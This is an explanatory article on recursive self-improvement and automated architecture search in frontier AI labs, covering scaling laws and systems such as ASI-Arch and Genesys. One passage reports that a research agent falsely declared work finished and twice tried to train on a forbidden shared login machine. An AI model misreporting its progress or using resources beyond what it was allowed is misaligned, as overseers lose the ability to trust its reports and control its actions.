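# Recursive self-improvement in frontier AI labs: automated architecture search, synthetic data and the pace of model development

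## What does recursive self-improvement mean in a lab that builds frontier models?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same for their own successors. The idea is decades old, and it is now a practical matter at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. These companies use their current models to help develop the next ones. Much of that help is ordinary programming, but some of it shapes the next model more directly. AI systems can search for better model designs and write training data, called synthetic data.

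The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design one better than itself. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

Observers disagree about how closely today's practice resembles Good's idea. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Some people, they write, see the early stages of Good's loop in the labs' use of AI, while others see something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets. The workshop reached no consensus on whether AI progress would accelerate or level off. Those who expect acceleration emphasize that AI systems can be copied. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence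 Explosion?*, only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, but a lab with an AI system that could do their job could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions more. If those copies built a better system, the effective workforce would grow again.

### One word for partial and for full automation

AI R&D automation means handing AI research and engineering work to AI systems, in part or in full. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this delegation as growing in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026. AI agents, models that act through software tools over many steps, write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge the results. Toner and colleagues use a broader definition that includes any use of AI that speeds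 up AI research and development. They do not try to separate AI that assists a researcher from AI that replaces one, because daily work mixes the two.

"Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is a less settled term. AISI notes that people often use it for the final stage of the process, where no human intervention is needed. RSI in that strict sense does not exist yet. Der Spiegel (2026) cites a statement by Anthropic that RSI systems had not been achieved but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared." But OpenAI has written of "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, as quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The blogger Linch (2026) goes further in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, placing the world in the "early-to-middle stages" of RSI.

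Most of the apparent conflict between these statements is over the meaning of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reports that some leading companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into model improvement, and others only to AI that works towards that goal fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that a kind of RSI in the loose sense has gone on for years, since people used each generation of models to write code for the systems that produced the next.

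Self-improvement can also be treated as a matter of degree. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale that researchers in China proposed in September 2026. At the lower levels, people still lead most of the development. Current practice is only partly self-improving by any of these definitions. According to Anthropic's own figure for August 2026, reported by GovAI, AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's internal AI R&D work with only high-level supervision.

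### From an idea to a released model

What a lab gains from automation depends on which stage of building a model it automates. Some stages mainly take people's time, others take compute (the amount of calculation available for experiments and training), and a few take weeks no matter how many people or chips the lab has.

Work on a new model starts with ideas. A researcher might propose a change to the architecture, meaning the neural network's layers, how they connect and what each computes. Other ideas concern the mixture of training text or how the lab scores the model's answers. Toner and colleagues assign this work to research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas to allocate compute to. This work requires people's time and almost no other resources.

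The lab then runs small experiments. It trains a model far smaller than the one it eventually wants, with and without the change, and compares the results. A single trial uses little compute, but labs run so many that the total is large. People spend their time on what Toner and colleagues call research engineer tasks: writing the code for an experiment, watching that it does not crash, fixing bugs and assembling datasets. AI systems have been most useful for these tasks so far. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, list software engineering, dataset creation and tuning a system towards a defined score among the things AI can already do. They name carrying out a research project from start to finish as an obvious gap.

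Ideas that succeed in small trials move to larger ones, often a series of runs of increasing size. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one, and two changes that each help alone may interfere when combined. The larger trials need much more compute per run, and researchers may wait days or weeks for a result.

Then the lab commits to pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicting each one from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A fairly small team can monitor the run, but the run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Each adjustment builds on the previous one, so they must be made in order, and adding chips shortens the run only up to a point.

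A pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so the lab uses post-training to make it useful. The lab shows the model examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This stage takes compute to run the attempts and people's time to devise tasks and ways to score them. It can also be slow, since an attempt at a long programming task may run for hours before a person or program can grade it.

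Safety testing follows, although some of it begins earlier. Staff and outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and if they find problems, the model may go back to post-training. Testing takes people's time and calendar time but comparatively little compute. The company's leaders then decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of the company's internal use of AI, states that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems".

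In practice the stages overlap. While one model is in pretraining, other teams test ideas for its successor. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start using a new model in their own work before the public can. The loop can therefore complete one or more cycles between two public releases. Faster coding does not shorten every stage equally. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, name the supply of compute and the time needed to train new systems as possible limits.

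### Loss, compute and scaling laws

Labs judge a pretraining run mainly by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model is given "She put the kettle on the" and assigns the next word, "stove", a probability of 0.25. Its loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39. A model that assigns "stove" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that assigns it a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. The pretraining loss is the average of this figure over a large sample of text.

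Loss can also be reported as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. For the single word above, perplexity is 4 for the weaker model and 2 for the better one, so the weaker model is as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Log-perplexity is the loss itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a "compressor" or, equivalently, a predictor. The equivalence comes from information theory, in which an ideal compressor needs two bits to store a word it gave a probability of one quarter, and one bit for a word it gave a probability of one half, so better prediction produces smaller files.

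Loss figures are comparable only on the same text, because some text is harder to predict. OpenAI therefore measured the loss of 13 of its models on one fixed sample of its own code, which it had held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Models with lower loss generally do better on tests, but on some tasks a model does no better than guessing until its loss falls below a certain level. Pretraining loss does not reflect whatever post-training adds.

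The compute needed for a pretraining run grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. A common rule of thumb for a conventional design is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Labs keep a separate budget, R&D compute, for the experiments that come before such a run.

Scaling laws are patterns that researchers have measured in how loss falls as compute, model size and data grow together. Loss falls smoothly, but each further step takes far more compute than the last. If, for illustration, each tenfold increase in compute removed a tenth of the remaining loss that training can remove (some loss will always remain, because no one can predict text perfectly), a lab starting from 1.00 would reach 0.90 with ten times the compute, 0.81 with a hundred times and 0.73 with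 a thousand times. A lab can fit the curve to a set of small runs and estimate how a run a hundred times larger will turn out before paying for it. But the curve applies to a particular architecture and kind of data, and it may move if either changes.

### Where design search and synthetic data enter

Architecture search looks for model designs that get more out of each unit of compute. If a new design reaches the same loss as the old one with half the compute, the lab has in effect doubled its chips for that purpose. Some companies track this as "effective compute", which Toner and colleagues explain in terms of the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss. The search happens at the stage of ideas and small experiments, where each trial uses so little compute that labs can run hundreds, and the best designs must still succeed in larger trials.

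Synthetic data addresses a shortage of training material. A scaling law describes what happens when fresh text grows along with the model, but the supply of good human writing is finite. A model can add to it by rewriting poor text or producing new text before pretraining begins. In post-training, the shortage is more often of tasks whose answers can be checked reliably, which people are slow to write. One employee of a frontier company told the workshop that internal AI tools had enabled him to generate about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made himself. Generating text and tasks with models saves considerable labour, but it also uses compute.

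Neither route brings a release date forward by itself. A lab that needs half as much compute for a given result can finish its training run sooner, or train for just as long and get a better model. Competition gives it reason to choose the better model. If it does, the saving makes the model more capable but doesn't shorten the interval between models.

### Three kinds of pace

People who say AI development is speeding up may mean that researchers get more work done, that capability rises faster, or that companies release models more often, and each of these can change without the others.

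Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's useful output. The evaluation nonprofit METR piloted a way to measure it in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure compares a newer model with an older one on a single task, so it does not measure the gain over working without AI.

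Progress does not rise in proportion to research labour, because testing ideas takes compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by R&D compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labour while compute stays fixed multiplies progress by about 1.46 (2 to the power 0.55). To double progress through labour alone, a lab would need about 3.5 times as much labour. Greenblatt chose the exponents and they could well be off, but it is hard to dispute that labour has diminishing returns when compute is fixed. OpenAI also cautions that overall progress will probably not rise as fast as its figures for agent use, code and experiments.

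The acceleration factor measures the pace of capability gains by dividing the current rate of AI progress by the rate in an earlier reference period. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold of this kind. The company reaches it when overall capability advances twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. An engineer writing code twice as fast does not meet that condition. The factor also depends on how capability is measured, since capability has no natural unit, and pretraining loss, a single benchmark and an index of many benchmarks can each give a different rate.

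Release frequency is the easiest of the three to observe and the furthest removed from the research. Suppose one company releases a model every six months, each scoring ten points higher on some test than the last, and another releases one every three months, each scoring five points higher. The second releases twice as often, but both improve at the same rate. A company can also release several versions of one pretrained model, or use its best model internally without disclosing it. Toner and colleagues propose tracking the gap between internal and public models because a lab that values automated research may hold back the model that does it.

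## How does automated architecture search work, and what has it found?

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the testing of network designs, and researchers began using it long before language models could write usable code. A program proposes a design, trains a small network with that design, measures how well it performs and uses the result to choose the next design. In early searches, the program could only combine parts from a list written by people. In more recent ones, a language model writes the design as code.

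### Space, method and score

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides automated architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program may propose. The search method is the rule it uses to pick the next design. The evaluation method is how it scores a design, and this step takes most of the compute because the obvious way to score a design is to train it in full.

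The number of possible networks grows quickly as layers are added. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) searched for image-recognition networks made of layers of filters, which are small grids of numbers that the network slides across a picture. For each layer, their program chose from four filter heights, four widths and four filter counts, which gives 64 possible layers. Six such layers can form about 69 billion networks (64 to the power 6), and they also allowed deeper networks and connections that skip layers. Later researchers reduced the number of options by searching for the design of one small block, or cell, and stacking copies of it in a fixed pattern.

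A search space like this already contains a lot of human knowledge, because every design in it has parts that people knew to work. The program cannot find designs outside that space.

### From 800 GPUs to less than one

Zoph and Le used one neural network, which they called the controller, to design others. It generated each design as a sequence of choices, such as a filter height and then a filter width. Their software built the network, trained it for 50 passes through the training images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training. The reward, R, was this accuracy cubed, which widens the gaps in reward between good designs. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the controller in proportion to R − b, where b is a moving average of earlier rewards. For example, if a design reached an accuracy of 0.93, R would be about 0.80. If b were 0.75, the controller would become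 slightly more likely to make the same choices again.

The software trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs, the chips used for most AI training, and tried 12,800 designs. The best one had an error rate of 3.65 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. This was 0.09 percentage points lower than the best earlier network with a similar scheme, although another hand-designed network in the same comparison reached 3.46 percent. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, a cell that the controller designed lowered the best perplexity by 3.6, to 62.4.

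Accounts differ on how much computing the search took. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks on 800 GPUs, and an earlier survey, *AutoML* (2019), gives 28 days. With 800 GPUs, the total was therefore between about 11,000 and 22,000 GPU-days.

Evolutionary search, which uses no controller, keeps a population of scored designs, copies a good one with a random change, scores the copy and discards older or weaker designs. In 2019 researchers at Google started such a search from the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and called the result the Evolved Transformer. Their later search, Primer (2021), altered the Transformer's program at the level of basic operations. Its two most useful changes were very small. One squared the output of a standard function inside the network, and the other added a short filter over neighbouring tokens to the attention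 mechanism.

The largest savings in compute came from changing how a search scores its designs. ENAS, a method from 2018, treats every candidate as part of one large network with shared weights, so the program can score a new design without training it from scratch. DARTS also shares weights, but instead of testing separate designs, it runs all the candidate operations at each point in the network at once and mixes their outputs in adjustable proportions. Ordinary training tunes the proportions, and the program finally keeps the operations with the largest shares. Li and Talwalkar estimate that a weight-sharing search takes roughly as much compute as training a single architecture in full. However, the scores are less accurate predictors of how a design would perform if trained on its own.

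Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTreeNAD*, collected published results on CIFAR-10 that show how far the cost fell:

| Search | How it chose designs | GPU-days | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 2.65 |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55 |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning, shared weights | 0.45 | 2.89 |
| DARTS | Gradual adjustment, shared weights | 4 | 2.76 |
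| Random search | Chance | 9.7 | 2.85 |

The last row weakens the case for the search methods in the other rows. Li and Talwalkar picked designs at random, stopped training the weak ones early and got an error of 2.85 percent, against the 2.89 percent published for ENAS. On Penn Treebank, their perplexity was 56.4, against 56.3 for ENAS. DARTS still beat this simple method, but when Li and Talwalkar added weight sharing, random search came close to DARTS on images and set a new best for NAS on Penn Treebank. They also checked 12 papers that had introduced NAS methods at leading conferences since 2018, and none had released enough material to reproduce its results exactly.

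If randomly chosen architectures do nearly as well as those found by a clever method, most of the value must lie in the search space, which people designed. Classical neural architecture search (NAS) automated the search within that space, which was the less valuable part of the work.

### Designs as programs

A language model can write a new kind of layer as ordinary code, so the search space becomes every program that will run as part of a network. Most of these programs are useless, and many fail in ways that a menu of tested parts would rule out. An agent therefore has to propose an idea, write the code, fix it when it crashes, train a small model, read the results and try again. It can also use research papers, error messages and notes on earlier experiments, which classical searches did not use.

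Two systems from 2025 applied this method to language models themselves.

### ASI-Arch

In a standard Transformer, the attention mechanism compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a running summary of fixed size, so its computation grows only in proportion to length. Researchers have proposed many versions of linear attention. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searches for better ones, starting from a published design called DeltaNet.

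Each cycle begins with an agent called the Researcher. It receives a parent design from the ten best so far, four more designs from ranks 11 to 50, and relevant entries from a library that summarizes about 100 papers on linear attention. It then writes the code for a new layer and a short motivation for it. A language model compares the motivation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects superficial variants. Another check tests the code for faults, such as a layer that gives the model access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

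An agent called the Engineer then trains a 20-million-parameter model with the new layer on one billion tokens. If the code crashes, a debugging agent reads the error log and repairs it. The software stops any training run that is less than half as fast as DeltaNet or has a suspiciously low loss. Finally, the Analyzer compares the design's results with those of its parent and siblings and writes notes for later cycles.

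A design's score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1. The first reflects its improvement on DeltaNet's loss, the second reflects its improvement on benchmarks, and the third is a language model's rating of qualities such as simplicity, efficiency and novelty. An S-shaped function compresses the first two, so a large gain raises the score little more than a moderate one. As the designs improved, these two numbers therefore varied less and less between them. After about 900 experiments, the language model's rating had a growing influence on which designs became parents of new ones.

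ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments at this small size, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed the filters. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and report that 105 were state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The whole project used about 20,000 GPU-hours.

The 105 designs are "state of the art" only in the sense that they outperformed other linear-attention designs of the same size after a short training run. The main comparisons do not include a standard Transformer. Xu and colleagues stress that the number of such designs grew almost linearly as the experiments went on, but any system with a steady success rate and a fixed threshold would show the same growth, whether or not its best design was improving. They also found that the 50 leading designs kept improving in loss and benchmark scores after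 the combined score had flattened, which is better evidence of progress.

The choice of baseline matters even more at 1.3 billion parameters. The best new design scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet on the average of 14 benchmarks. Xu and colleagues describe this as nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, a strong human design that scored 0.34 points above DeltaNet, but the lead over Mamba2 itself is 0.63 points. The average is also noisy. Gated DeltaNet, a refinement of DeltaNet that had beaten it at both smaller sizes, scored 0.58 points below it at this one, mostly because of one benchmark of yes-or-no questions. If one benchmark can move the average by almost half a point, a lead of 0.63 or even 0.97 is weak evidence that a design is better. The five designs also gained less on unfamiliar tests, with an average gain of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search and 0.29 on six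 that had not.

The comparison also trains every design on the same amount of text, but labs care about compute. DeltaNet trained at 5,063 tokens per second, and the five new designs at between 3,426 and 4,168. In the same time as the new designs, DeltaNet could have been trained on roughly 20 to 50 percent more text. The new designs also used at least 40 percent more memory. It is therefore unclear whether any of them performs better than the design it started from when both use the same amount of compute.

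A language model traced about half of the ideas in all 1,773 designs to the library of papers, 38 percent to the system's own earlier experiments and 10 percent to neither. Among the 105 best designs, it traced 6.6 percent to neither. The best designs mostly combined short filters with gates, which control how much of a signal passes through, and both are well-known components. Rules drawn from these designs also improved three other families of efficient designs, by 0.14 to 2.05 points. The specialized workflow seems to matter too. With the same language model and 120 attempts each, ASI-Arch produced usable designs 37 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose coding system in the style of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

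### Genesys

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a system that searched a wider range of architectures. It started with five human designs, including the Transformer and Mamba2, and could change any part of them.

Genesys uses genetic programming, a form of evolutionary search that evolves programs. It represents each design as a tree of code units, such as an attention unit. Three times out of four, it mutates a design by having a language model rewrite one unit. One time out of five, it crosses two designs by combining their units, and occasionally it starts from scratch. One agent writes a research proposal for the change, and another reviews it critically. Other agents plan and write the code only if the proposal scores high enough.

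Genesys writes a design one unit at a time because a model is unlikely to get every unit right in a single attempt. Suppose a design has five units and the model gets each one right half the time. It would then get the complete design right once in 32 attempts on average. If the system instead checks each unit as it is written and keeps the good ones, it needs about two attempts per unit, or about ten short attempts in all. In a test on 100 proposals, Genesys turned 92 percent into valid code, compared with about 6 percent when a model had to write the whole design at once. Most of the benefit came from an automatic checker, without which the figure fell to 30 percent.

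To limit training compute, Cheng and colleagues used a "ladder of scales". They planned to train about 1,000 designs at 14 million parameters, on 0.7 billion tokens each, and progressively fewer at each larger size, ending with five designs at 350 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. A design's fitness is its average benchmark score across the sizes tested. Their system, Genesys, also records how many sizes each design has been tested at, and tends to use larger runs for designs that score well but have had few tests. It produced 1,162 designs and pretrained 1,062 of them.

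Cheng and colleagues also switched off parts of the system to see what each contributed. Over the first 300 designs, the average fitness of the population rose by 4.1 percent with the full system, 3.4 percent without access to papers, and 2.2 percent without experimental results. When Genesys could modify only the five original designs, and never its own, it made almost no progress. The gains depended on designs building on one another, which is some evidence that the loop works as intended.

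The finished designs are less impressive than the headline result suggests. Cheng and colleagues report that their designs matched or beat the human ones on six of nine benchmarks at 350 million parameters. Those six results are spread over five designs, and no single design beat all the human ones on more than three benchmarks. Geogate, a variant of the Transformer, had the best average score at 61.81, compared with 61.78 for the ordinary Transformer. The other four new designs averaged between 59.05 and 60.61. Many scores are also close to chance. On one test of grammatical judgement, every trained model scored between 53 and 57 percent, where guessing gives 50.

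ASI-Arch and Genesys show that language models can run the whole cycle of architecture research and produce working designs that roughly match good human ones. Neither clearly improved on them. The largest models trained in either project had no more than 1.3 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the best designs would still perform well at the size of a frontier model.

### What the language model adds

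*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents AgentNAS, a system that separates the language model's contribution from that of the search. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments, first designs and tests up to 160 networks for a given task. It then divides the best network into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each slot. Finally, a conventional evolutionary search tries up to 160 combinations of these alternatives.

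AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 small tasks, which ranged from classifying satellite data to predicting the results of chess games. On ten tasks, the language model's own design already beat the best published one. The evolutionary search added less, with a significant further improvement on three of the six tasks that Jeong and colleagues repeated with ten random seeds each. The language model tended to make fast progress and then stall, and on several tasks, switching to evolutionary search at that point worked better than getting more proposals from the model.

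Within the space that the language model had built, random search again did about as well as evolution, with each ahead on three of six tasks. The choice of space mattered much more than the search method. On one image task, 160 random designs from the language model's space led to an error of 11 percent, while 1,000 random designs from a broad space that earlier researchers had defined led to 69 percent. This agrees with Li and Talwalkar's finding, except that a language model now builds the space, which used to need an expert. Weaker language models designed good networks but sometimes failed to build a usable space around them.

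Loo and Braga-Neto (2026), in *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*, searched for neural operators, networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations, using five kinds of building block that people had fixed in advance. In half of their 30 runs a language model proposed and reviewed the designs, and in the other half simple rules did. The errors were indistinguishable on all five problems, and the runs with a language model took two to four times as long. The model favoured different designs, nearly always mixing several kinds of block, though its instructions partly encouraged this. It had only 12 billion parameters, and a stronger model might have done better. Still, the result fits with AgentNAS. Language models seem to help most when they can define the options themselves, and little when they only choose from a fixed set.

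EvoTreeNAD addresses another part of the problem, choosing which earlier design to develop further. It keeps every design in a family tree and rates each one by the average score of the best few among itself and its descendants. Suppose one design's family has scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and another's has 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The second family has the higher overall average, but the first has produced the better designs, so a rating based only on the top half of each family would favor the first. The system recalculates these ratings after every experiment, so it can return to a branch it had neglected.

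Yu and colleagues compared this rule with three simpler ones on CIFAR-10, running each three times with 100 designs per run. EvoTreeNAD averaged 97.25 percent accuracy, compared with 96.71 percent for asking the model for a new design every time and 96.77 percent for always continuing from the best of the latest designs. The differences are small, but the worst EvoTreeNAD run beat the best run of every other rule. In longer searches, EvoTreeNAD found a design with 2.05 percent error, and that search took 0.63 GPU-days. This is only slightly better than the 2.08 percent that ProxylessNAS, a classical search from 2019, reached with a smaller network.

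### Ten weeks with one agent

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, put one general-purpose language model in charge of a single design problem for about ten weeks to study how it conducts research, since final scores reveal little about this. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. Its task was to improve an image-recognition Transformer with an unusual attention mechanism, which could relate the features of a picture to one another but not its locations. The agent changed one thing at a time, kept the change if accuracy rose and undid it otherwise.

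Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7 to 96.6 percent, with four-fifths of the gain coming from the first experiment. In it, the agent added a feed-forward layer, a standard part of a Transformer, which the log lists as a change of settings rather than code. Eight of the next 12 experiments also succeeded, but only six of the following 29 helped, by an average of 0.17 points each, and the agent kept proposing similar experiments.

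The researchers ended the stall by giving the system access to papers and permission to change the code. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5 to 76 percent, and accuracy began to improve again. Because the researchers introduced the new tools and new instructions together, the study does not show which made the difference.

The agent stalled again on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images. Two of 18 experiments succeeded, for a total gain of 0.26 points from a network with 20 percent more parameters. The agent repeatedly noted the problem, at one point writing "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on the same design.

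Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to their rule that the agent must keep or discard each change immediately. Under that rule, it cannot go back to an earlier design or combine two ideas that fail separately but might work together. They attribute two other habits to the model itself, which returned to small changes after a bold idea failed and relied on the same few well-known papers. This division is a hypothesis because they studied only one agent on one problem in one run.

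Some of the agent's conclusions also did not hold for a larger network. Three training choices that had raised accuracy in a network with 5.8 million parameters lowered it in one with 22 million, on a harder set of images. The agent had kept these choices without comment, and it retested them only after the researchers told it to tune its training settings again.

The agent also had more mundane failures. It sometimes declared its work finished when it had only submitted a job, or mistook a queued job for a running one. Twice it tried to train a network on a shared login computer where this was forbidden. Its research log eventually grew too long for it to use effectively, so the researchers had it write a shorter summary. They fixed most of these problems with clearer instructions or small programs, and during active periods they spent one to two hours a day supervising the run. They also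 made the decisions that the agent did not make for itself, such as when a line of work was exhausted and when to stop.

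## Do designs that win in small experiments still win at frontier scale?

Some of the choices that Safdar and Saadeldin's agent made failed in a network only about four times the size, and the gap between a frontier lab's small experiments and its full-size models is much wider. A first-round trial in ASI-Arch took about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and a pretraining run with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes 50 million times as many, counting six operations per parameter per token in both cases. No lab can afford to train hundreds of candidate designs at full size, so any search, automated or not, has to judge them by how they perform in small models.

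### How a worse design can overtake

Suppose a search compares two designs, and C is the training compute as a multiple of that used in one small trial. Design A reaches a loss of 3.00 × C^(−0.050), and design B reaches 3.03 × C^(−0.052). (For simplicity, the formulas leave out the loss that no training can remove.) In the small trial C is 1, so B's loss is 1 percent higher. But B's loss falls slightly faster as compute grows, and the two are equal when C^0.002 = 1.01, or C = 1.01^500, which is about 145.

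| Budget (C) | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.030 |
| 100 | 2.383 | 2.385 |
| 10,000 | 1.893 | 1.877 |
| 50 million | 1.236 | 1.205 |

At the largest budget, a lab that had chosen A would need about two-thirds more compute to match B. A search that keeps only the winners of its small trials would miss this, because it discards B in the first round. A second trial with 100 times the compute would not help, because B would still be slightly behind. Where new designs are built from the best earlier ones, as in ASI-Arch and Genesys, the search also misses any designs it might have built from B.

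### Scaling ladders

The remedy is to train each candidate design at several sizes, fit a curve to its losses and promote the few designs with the lowest predicted loss at the size the lab cares about. In the example, B trails by 1 percent at the smallest budget, 0.54 percent at ten times that budget and 0.07 percent at a hundred times, so the fitted curves would show that B is about to take the lead.

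The estimate is sensitive to small measurement errors, though. If the exponents differed by 0.001 instead of 0.002, B would overtake at about 21,000 times the small budget instead of 145 times. A half-percent error in one measurement at the largest size is enough to change the estimated difference by that much.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace much of the error in small trials to hyperparameters, the training settings that people choose in advance, such as how far each adjustment moves the parameters. They could not fit a usable scaling curve with only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. With 64 they got a rough curve, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. About 8 percent of random settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million.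 A search that trains each new design once, with settings that suited its parent design, may therefore reject a good design because the settings were wrong for it.

Even with thorough tuning, the curves that Lourie and colleagues fitted were reliable for only about one further order of magnitude. Beyond that, repeated samples from the same design gave very different forecasts. They also compared two places to put a Transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal signals in a stable range. The now-standard placement was better at every size they tested. When they fitted the two curves independently, the older placement appeared to win eventually, but it did not when they assumed that both designs had the same lowest possible loss. They chose the standard placement, partly because it was easier to tune. An automated filter would need another way to make that judgement.

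Ladders are practical because small runs use so little compute. If the amount of text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at one billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. A lab could test 1,000 designs at 4 million parameters, with 256 settings each, using about as much compute as four runs at one billion. By the same rule, one run at 100 billion parameters uses as much compute as 10,000 runs at one billion, so few designs can be tested at that size.

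Testing designs at increasingly large sizes also takes time. Lourie and colleagues' smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU. In a study at the Chinese company Tencent, a model with 1.2 billion parameters took about 16 hours to train on eight chips, and one with 3 billion took about three days on 16 chips. A lab can run all the trials of one size at once, but it needs their results before it can choose which designs to test at the next size.

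### Few changes to the Transformer carry over

Most published improvements to the Transformer were never widely adopted. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase and compared each with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters, using the same training settings. Most did not help. The exceptions were mainly minor changes, designs that had more parameters or ran more slowly, and designs first developed in the same codebase. The Evolved Transformer, which was found by automated search, was among a group of architectures that generally did poorly. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct, so coding errors are unlikely to explain the results. The tests show that published gains often fail to carry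 over to another codebase, but because they used only one model size, they don't show whether gains grow or shrink with scale.

Researchers long assumed that an algorithmic improvement saves about the same fraction of compute in a small model as in a large one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Consistent with this assumption, it found that changes in scaling exponents contributed negligibly.

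Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this enormous gain in small models and could not find it. Most of the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together the changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the individual savings, so the gains partly overlap. When they trained models of several sizes, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, grew from a factor of about 8 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. But a Transformer with modern components improved with scale at almost the same rate as one with older components.

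Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and accounted for a total gain of about 3,360 times. They attribute 88 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of text. The exact figures are unreliable, because the largest model behind the curves had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. The finding that these two changes supplied most of the gain is more reliable, since it held when they varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent. Their experiments did not cover mixtures of experts, better data or anything invented after 2023.

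Neither of the two changes is quite like design B. The Transformer already beat the LSTM in small models, so a search at that size would have kept it but underestimated its advantage. The better balance between model size and amount of training text made almost no difference at the compute budgets researchers first studied, so a small-scale search could easily have dismissed it. Gundlach and colleagues raise only the possibility that some designs lose at small scale and win at large scale. If such designs exist, few people would know of them, because researchers would normally have dropped them early.

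*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests the pattern may also exist because developers kept adding compute and so found algorithms suited to large scale. It gives an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. When A is already larger than T, designs from automated search that doubled A would not raise capability until the lab got more compute.

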